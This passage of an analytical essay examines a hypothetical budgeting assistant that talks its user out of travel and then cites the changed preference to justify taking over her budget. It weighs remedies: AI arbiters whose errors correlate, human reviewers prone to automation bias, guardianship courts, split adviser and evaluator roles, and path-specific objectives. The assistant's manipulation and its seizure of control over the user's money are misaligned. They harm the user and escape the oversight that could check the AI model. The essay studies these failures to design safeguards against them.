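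$$p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$$

If each judge errs 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both err is 0.04 + 0.096, or 13.6%. The second judge then prevents about a third of the first one's wrongful overrides, whereas an independent judge would prevent four-fifths.

| Correlation of errors | Both judges wrong | Chance that the second judge confirms the first one's mistake |
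|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.16 | 6.6% | 33% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The three middle correlations come from real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The correlation of errors between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. Together the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

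Adding more models therefore helps less than it seems to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

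Even choosing an arbiter from another developer may achieve little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general version of the formula above and tests it on 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading their verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share also depends on each model's own error rate, so an arbiter's lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of its independence.

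Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For Maya, this would mean asking each judge separately whether her January wish is more reliable than her November one, and whether her November wish is more reliable than her January one. If both judges answer yes to both questions, they share a mistake. But the method misses errors when the judges consistently give the same wrong answer. In the study, it detected between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending partly on how the researchers read the verdicts.

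Requiring two judges to agree also prevents some justified overrides. If each judge misses 20% of real defects, both will catch only 64% of them when their errors are independent, and 73.6% when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Blocking a justified override matters little for a holiday, but it could be dangerous in an emergency.

An AI arbiter is therefore more useful for refusing overrides than for authorising them. Even at a correlation of 0.6, a second model that could veto overrides would stop about a third of the mistaken ones, with almost no drawback. Its agreement, however, is weak evidence that the first system was right.

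### A person who knows the user

Maya's friend Ana knows things about her that a budget wouldn't show, such as how Maya talks about her nieces. Ana is also likely to make different mistakes than the assistant does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

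That advantage shrinks if Ana starts from the assistant's conclusion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions had been right for the first ten mammograms, so the readers had a reason to trust them. An assistant that has managed Maya's bills without a mistake since January has earned trust in the same way.

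Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases, although using the advice was optional. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed the advice 55% of the time whether or not the AI was biased.

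People seem to defer less to automated advice in their ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive reliance on it and four that didn't, but the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and found that judges often overrode them. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in doctors' notes that they had copied the chatbot's assessments.

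Ana is more like the volunteers in the laboratory than these judges, because she has no training in assessing people's finances and will probably do it only once. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If Ana can approve the takeover with one click but has to read ten months of conversations to refuse it, she will be tempted to approve it.

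*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists some known remedies, including having reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. Ana could talk to Maya, read a short log of the remarks about travel, and write down what she thinks before opening the assistant's case. A financial counsellor could do the same and would be better at recognising serious money trouble, but wouldn't know why the trip mattered.

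Maya should choose this person before she starts using the assistant, or at least without its help. An assistant that talks its user out of visiting people can also leave her with fewer people who know her well enough to judge.

### A court

Courts already decide whether to give one person control over another adult's money or care, usually through guardianship. The person asking for control has sometimes influenced the adult, which makes these cases an unusually close precedent for an AI system that overrides preferences it caused.

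In *Matter of LE (NS)* (2026), two daughters asked a New York trial court to make them guardians of their mother. They said a third daughter had gained undue influence over her. The mother had given the third daughter power of attorney, was paying her $10,000 a month for companionship, and had left her half the estate. The third daughter asked the court to dismiss the case or make her the guardian instead.

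The judge appointed an independent evaluator and a separate lawyer for the mother, and interviewed her twice in private. Everyone agreed that she could look after herself, and she could explain why she treated her daughters differently. The judge refused to appoint a guardian.

New York's rules make a takeover difficult to justify. If the adult objects, the court needs clear and convincing evidence that she is likely to suffer harm because she can't manage her affairs and doesn't adequately understand this. The court must also choose the least restrictive form of help. Maya pays her rent and understands what she is giving up, so the assistant would almost certainly lose, even if the court accepted that her new preference resulted from influence. Influence is "undue" only if it amounts to coercion, and ordinary advice doesn't.

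When the influence is serious, courts can separate whether a person needs help from who should provide it. In the New York Appellate Division's *In re Ardelia R* (2006), a brother had told his sister to sign a power of attorney without reading it, then withdrawn money from her accounts and failed to account for much of it. The court held that he was unsuitable to be her guardian and, according to FindLaw's text of the decision, upheld the appointment of an independent one. An accurate arbiter can break the loop by giving the job to someone else in this way.

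Courts sometimes refuse to put anyone in control. *Undue Influence and Limited Capacity Do Not Necessarily Justify Conservatorship* describes a Californian, Aaron, whose lawyer had to ask a woman named Connie to return his keys and belongings so that he could go home. Connie asked a court to put her in charge of him and his property. The judge found that Aaron was clearly subject to undue influence but didn't need anyone in charge of him. In another case, a New York court refused to appoint a guardian for a frail elderly man, even though the evidence otherwise supported it, because his earlier directives provided for his care and property.

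Guardianship is an imperfect model. *Balancing Protection and Autonomy* (2025) points to widespread reports of abuse, including the campaign to free Britney Spears. Guardianship cases can also be slow. The daughters in *Matter of LE (NS)* filed their petition in August 2025 and got a decision in April 2026, and Maya's fare would have expired well before a decision took that long. But a court offers more than most companies do to the users they overrule, because it has to give reasons and the losing side can appeal.

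### Cost, privacy and a bad rule

The cost of human review depends mostly on how often a company wants to override people. Suppose it has a million users and each review takes two hours. If it proposes overriding one user in 1,000 each year, the reviews take 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If it proposes overriding 5% of users, they take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 jobs. A company that finds this too expensive could propose fewer overrides.

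Privacy is harder to protect, because an arbiter who reads everything may learn about Maya's debts, her health and her quarrels with her sister, which she may not want Ana to know about. The arbiter could search the conversations only for remarks about travel, but if the assistant chooses the extracts, it again controls what the arbiter sees. Maya should be able to pick a stranger as arbiter, limit the search or refuse altogether. Except in an emergency, a refusal should end the matter and leave her in control of her money.

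The arbiter may also share the assistant's faulty theory of defective preferences. If the welfare rule treats any preference that formed after the person's options narrowed as defective, an independent arbiter could apply the rule correctly and still approve the takeover. The two-judge calculation gives no protection here, because it counts only mistakes in applying a standard, and neither judge has made one. The arbiter therefore needs the power to reject the rule as well as the result. New York's approach is safer because it starts with what the person can do, which is easier to agree on than what she should want.

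### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime?

An override needs approval beforehand if waiting would do little harm and the override would last or give the system more control. Review can come afterwards if a short, limited override might prevent something irreversible. Courts make similar exceptions. In a case before the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2023), an agency obtained an emergency guardian for a woman whose son held her power of attorney, and filed another petition nine days later.

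| What the assistant proposes | Who decides, and when | Until there is a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taking lasting control of someone's budget | A court, beforehand | The user keeps control, and the assistant may warn her once |
| Restoring an earlier plan, such as Maya's trip | Someone to whom the user has given that power, beforehand | The assistant may hold a refundable seat for a day |
| Delaying a large and unusual payment | A human reviewer outside the company, within 24 hours | The delay ends after 24 hours unless the reviewer extends it |
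| Calling for help when someone's life is in danger | A human reviewer outside the company, afterwards | The call goes ahead but gives the assistant no other powers |

A company shouldn't get control of a competent adult's money more easily than her own daughters could, even if a court seems excessive for a budgeting app. If Maya has given nobody the power to restore her plans, Ana can urge her to think again but can't authorise the booking.

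While a case is open, whoever may have caused the problem should not have control. In a case that a New York court heard from November 2014 to February 2015, a person accused of undue influence already controlled a woman's savings, received her mail and paid her bills. The court decided that an independent person should take charge of her income and liquid assets until it ruled. If Maya's assistant controls her budget when she complains, it should immediately hand control back to her, or to someone neutral if she can't manage it.

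The assistant should also stop talking about travel while the arbiter considers the case, since otherwise it could keep shaping the evidence. If the arbiter misses the deadline, the proposed override should lapse. Treating silence as approval would reward the company for sending more cases than the arbiter could review.

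## Does it help to separate persuading from judging?

A court or a human reviewer can decide whether an assistant may take over someone's budget, but neither could keep up with the smaller judgements an assistant makes every day, such as whether to question a purchase. For these, a company could split the assistant in two, so that the component that talks to Maya doesn't also decide whether her preferences are defective. Many US government agencies have a similar problem, because they investigate people, accuse them and then decide their cases.

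### How the law divides the roles

In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the Supreme Court considered deportation hearings run by a single official. According to Justia's summary, this presiding inspector questioned the immigrant and the government's witnesses, presented the evidence for the charges, could add a charge, and then drafted the findings and a proposed order. The Court held that this arrangement was contrary to the purpose of the Administrative Procedure Act, which was to reduce the evils of combining prosecution with judgement.

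The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case for an agency from taking part in the decision or advising on it, except publicly as a witness or counsel. The employee who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators or prosecutors, and may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all sides have notice and a chance to take part. But these rules exempt the heads of the agency, so commissioners who head an agency can approve a complaint and later rule on it.

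The U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) shows how far the Constitution allows one body to both investigate and judge. Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, over claims that he had practised under another name, split fees and let an unlicensed doctor operate. The board then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation.

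The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that board members were honest, and held that combining investigation with judgement doesn't by itself make a hearing unfair. Deciding whether there is enough evidence to bring a case is different from deciding who is right after hearing both sides. The board could therefore clear Larkin without admitting that it had been wrong to investigate him. But the Court said the risk of bias is too high if the judge has a financial interest in the result, and that it would be a serious problem if the first view of the facts ruled out a fair hearing later. It also distinguished reviews of an official's own earlier decision, which its precedents required a different person to conduct.

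In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a judge must step aside after "significant, personal involvement" as a prosecutor in a critical decision in the case, according to FindLaw's text of the decision. The Court feared that such a judge would want to preserve the earlier result, perhaps without realising it. As Philadelphia's district attorney, Ronald Castille had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams in 1986. Almost 30 years later, as Pennsylvania's chief justice, he took part in a decision that reinstated Williams's death sentence after a lower court had found that prosecutors suppressed evidence. The Court held that the passage of time and the involvement of other people didn't remove the risk, and that it made no difference whether Castille's vote was decisive.

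Chief Justice Roberts dissented. He thought Castille had no earlier position to defend, because Castille had to decide whether Williams's petition came too late, a question he had never considered as a prosecutor.

Both cases discuss the danger that judges become "psychologically wedded" to a position. In Maya's case, that bias would work against the loop, because an assistant wedded to its own advice would call her new thrift sensible, which leads to preference laundering. To complete the loop, the assistant has to call the thrift defective even though it helped produce it. If its score rises when it controls her budget, it has a reason to do that. The rule against judging with money at stake is therefore more important for preventing the loop. The concern in *Williams* returns if the assistant has to decide whether its own remarks caused the defect, because it would then be judging its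 own conduct.

### Giving the roles to different components

Suppose the company divides Maya's assistant into an adviser and an evaluator. The adviser talks to her and may recommend things, while the evaluator decides whether a preference is defective. The company never scores the adviser on the results of the evaluator's decisions, and never scores the evaluator on savings. The adviser may give evidence to the evaluator, but only in a record that Maya can read and answer.

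Some invented numbers show what this achieves. Suppose that persuading a user to give up travel costs the adviser 1 point, perhaps because some users get annoyed and close the app. It also raises the chance of an override from 0.1 to 0.5, and an override is worth 10 points. If overrides count towards the adviser's score, its expected gain from persuading is

$$(0.5-0.1)\times 10-1=3$$

If they don't count, persuading simply loses 1 point.

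The separation needn't be perfect to remove the incentive to persuade. If a share $\lambda$ of the override's value reaches the adviser's score, persuasion earns $4\lambda-1$, which is positive only when $\lambda$ is above 25%. But if an override is worth 100 points, the threshold falls to 2.5%. The separation therefore has to be stricter when a company gains more by controlling its users' affairs.

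The adviser may have another reason to persuade. Suppose its score includes savings and rises by 2 points when a user gives up travel, even if no override follows.

| What counts towards the adviser's score | Gain from persuading |
|---|---|
| Overrides only | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Neither overrides nor savings | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Overrides and savings | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |
| Savings only | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Separating the roles here reduces the gain from 5 to 1, but the adviser still persuades, and the chance of an override still rises to 0.5. This is close to Maya's case, where the assistant disparaged travel to raise savings and the takeover came later. Separation does make the incentive easier to remove, since a penalty of just over 1 point would now be enough.

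Neither an honest evaluator nor an accurate arbiter solves this problem. Investigators normally look for facts that already exist, but the adviser changes what Maya wants, like an undercover officer who talks someone into buying drugs. The law has a separate defence of entrapment for such cases, and the evaluator similarly needs a no-reliance rule.

### Removing the reward for changing a preference

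A stronger approach is to stop rewarding the adviser for anything it gains by changing what Maya wants. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to do this for any "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences. They call something delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They also mention that designers might leave something out of a system's reward to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law regardless of its political consequences.

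The method starts with a diagram of causes and effects. The remark that travel is a waste can raise the savings score by changing Maya's preference, which then changes what she buys. Advice about a cheaper fare can raise it without changing what she wants. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. If $a$ is the system's action, $\bar a$ is a default action, and $Z$ is the person's preferences, an ordinary system maximises the expected value of $U(a,Z_a)$, while a path-specific one maximises that of

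$$U(a,Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $Z_{\bar a}$ stands for the preferences Maya would have had if the system had taken the default action. If the default is to say nothing about travel, the company scores the remark as if she wanted her trip as much as she would have without the remark. In that calculation she buys the ticket, so the remark saves nothing. The 2 points in the table disappear along with the 4, and persuasion again loses 1. Finding her a cheaper fare still earns points, because she would have wanted that anyway.

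Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but somebody is standing in the way on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while a path-specific agent, scored as if the person were still in the way, takes the long one.

The path-specific agent takes the short path if the person is in the river for some other reason, including when the agent pushed them in by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of making a random move at each step, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, partly because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since an agent should respond to the world as it is. But it also means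 a self-licensing loop can arise without an incentive to start one. An adviser with no reason to change Maya's preferences may do so anyway, and the assistant may then use the change as a ground for control. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to create that ground, but a no-reliance rule is still necessary to stop the system from using it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation of article recommendations, with ten types of user and ten types of article. By design, users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Path-specific scoring slowed this drift in preferences but did not stop it, and it did not meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at random.

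The method is therefore safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that people's political views may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. The small effect of a chatbot's occasional remarks about basic income is consistent with this. Maya's views on travel may be less stable, since she discusses her spending with the same assistant every week.

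Developers also have to estimate what Maya would have wanted under the default action. They can simulate a trustworthy default policy, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze her preferences as they were at the start. Freezing is simplest but doesn't account for her rent increase. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments generally can't identify these effects over several steps, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. Developers also have to decide which parts of a person's life count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is a complicated ethical decision.

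### Planning less far ahead

A simpler proposal is to shorten the system's planning horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it considers. If the adviser considers only this week's score, a takeover in November can't make up for the 1 point it loses now by persuading. Carroll and colleagues found two ways that a shorter horizon can reduce a system's incentive to influence people. The system can't learn a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon, and even if it can influence someone in time, it may not have enough time left to benefit.

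But some influence benefits the system immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people lose faith in the recommendations. Clickbait is the best choice for a system that plans one step ahead, but a system with a longer horizon would avoid it because of the later losses. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A budgeting assistant scored each week would have the same problem. Preparing for a takeover months away wouldn't raise its score, but talking Maya out of a restaurant meal on Friday would. It would also fail to account for the risk that constant criticism makes users delete the app in spring. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted.

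### How the separation can fail

The cheapest way to build an adviser and an evaluator is to give one model two sets of instructions. Both roles then share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so training the adviser to disparage travel may also change how the evaluator rates travel. Using two models avoids this, but different models often make the same mistakes, as the research on AI arbiters showed.

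Shared memory can undo the separation even if the adviser and evaluator are different models. Suppose the adviser stores a note that Maya is careless with money, and the evaluator reads it before considering her case. The evaluator then starts from the adviser's conclusion, and Maya may never know that the note exists. *Separation of functions*, a US transport rule in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, addresses a similar problem by barring staff on the prosecuting side of certain cases from privately giving decision-makers advice or factual material.

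*Withrow* describes an earlier case, *In re Murchison*, that shows why this matters. A Michigan judge questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then tried them himself. He had probably relied on his own impressions of the secret session, which the defence couldn't test by cross-examination. The evaluator, like an outside arbiter, should therefore work from the original conversations, and Maya should be able to see and dispute everything it reads. After Larkin won in the lower court, Wisconsin's medical board adopted a stricter separation, in which one member handled each investigation and the others stayed out of it.

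Joint training restores the incentive more directly. If the company trains both components to increase total revenue per user, the adviser again benefits from overrides, however carefully the company separates their memories. Choosing between versions can have the same effect. Suppose the company trains ten advisers without rewarding them for overrides, then releases the one whose users bring in the most money over a year. That may well be the one that produces the most takeovers. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, the best recommenders periodically replaced the worst, so the researchers applied their correction to the scores used to select which ones survived. A company would need to correct its scores in the same way whenever it compares versions of its product.

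Common ownership is the hardest connection to remove, and the law allows some of it. According to *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to separate accusing from deciding internally, to limit the unfairness of letting one agency do both. In Minnesota, according to Mitchell Hamline's *MAP Chapter 3.7* (2015), one assistant attorney general commonly represents an agency's staff in a licensing case while another advises the board that decides it, though both work for the attorney general.

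A company is harder to trust with this arrangement because it may profit from the decision. A manager responsible for revenue can set both components' scores, or replace an evaluator that finds too few defects. Adding the adviser to a panel of evaluators as one vote among five wouldn't be safe either. *Williams* points out that a biased member can persuade the others, so the whole decision is suspect even if that member's vote wasn't needed. Internal separation seems reasonable for deciding whether to query a purchase, but any decision that gives the company lasting control should go to somebody outside it.

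### One system that both steers and evaluates

Kanwal and Tran's "Constructive Alignment" takes nearly the opposite approach. A single system estimates a person's well-being, which includes how well she flourishes and how far she gets what she wants. The system tries to improve her well-being while its actions help to shape her preferences. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, because people form their preferences partly through the tools they use. They point out that moral education and public health programmes shape preferences on purpose. They also object that requiring every version of a person to agree would often leave a system doing nothing.

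Their proposal doesn't allow the system to steer people however it likes. It sets five limits, which would affect Maya differently.

| Limit | What it requires | Effect in Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little lasting conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values | Counts against making her save at her family's expense |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she accepts how things went | Probably met, because she is content in November |
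| Bounded influence | Caps on how far and how fast the system shifts her preferences | Restricts the remarks about waste if the caps are low enough |
| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't add to factual errors that shape her preferences | Forbids giving her the idea that she can't afford the fare |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants | Counts against taking over her budget |

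These limits would make a self-licensing loop much less likely, and the last one might stop the takeover by itself. But the system has to infer Maya's preferences and beliefs from their conversations, and a mistake can affect both its goals and its check on whether it is within the limits. If it is wrongly certain that she is bad with money, it will give little weight to keeping her options open, much as an overconfident robot in the off-switch game gives little weight to waiting. Reflective endorsement relies on preferences the system has helped to form. Inner coherence can also improve for a bad reason. If Maya stops caring about her sister, saving money no longer conflicts with visiting her.

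Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their proposal isn't a complete solution and other limits could be reasonable. They leave open how to measure each limit and how strict to make it, and think the requirements should increase with a system's influence. Their model includes some separation, because designers and institutions decide how the system presents information and frames options, while the system chooses its actions within that structure. But they later call for algorithms that plan the presentation and the actions together, which would weaken this safeguard.

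A system that steers preferences has an advantage when the service is meant to change the user. A good mathematics tutor may get a bored pupil interested in the subject, but if the developers treated that interest as delicate, a path-specific objective would not reward the tutor for it. The same problem would arise for a therapy chatbot whose patient wanted to stop dreading other people.

A system can be allowed to steer without also judging the results. Kanwal and Tran's limits define which policies are acceptable but don't require the system to check its own compliance, so a separate evaluator could do that. Suppose Maya had asked in January for help becoming thriftier. The company could then score the adviser on her progress. An evaluator that gains nothing from her savings could ask her every few months, away from the adviser, whether she still wants to change. If she says no, the adviser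 stops, and she keeps control of her budget whatever she answers.
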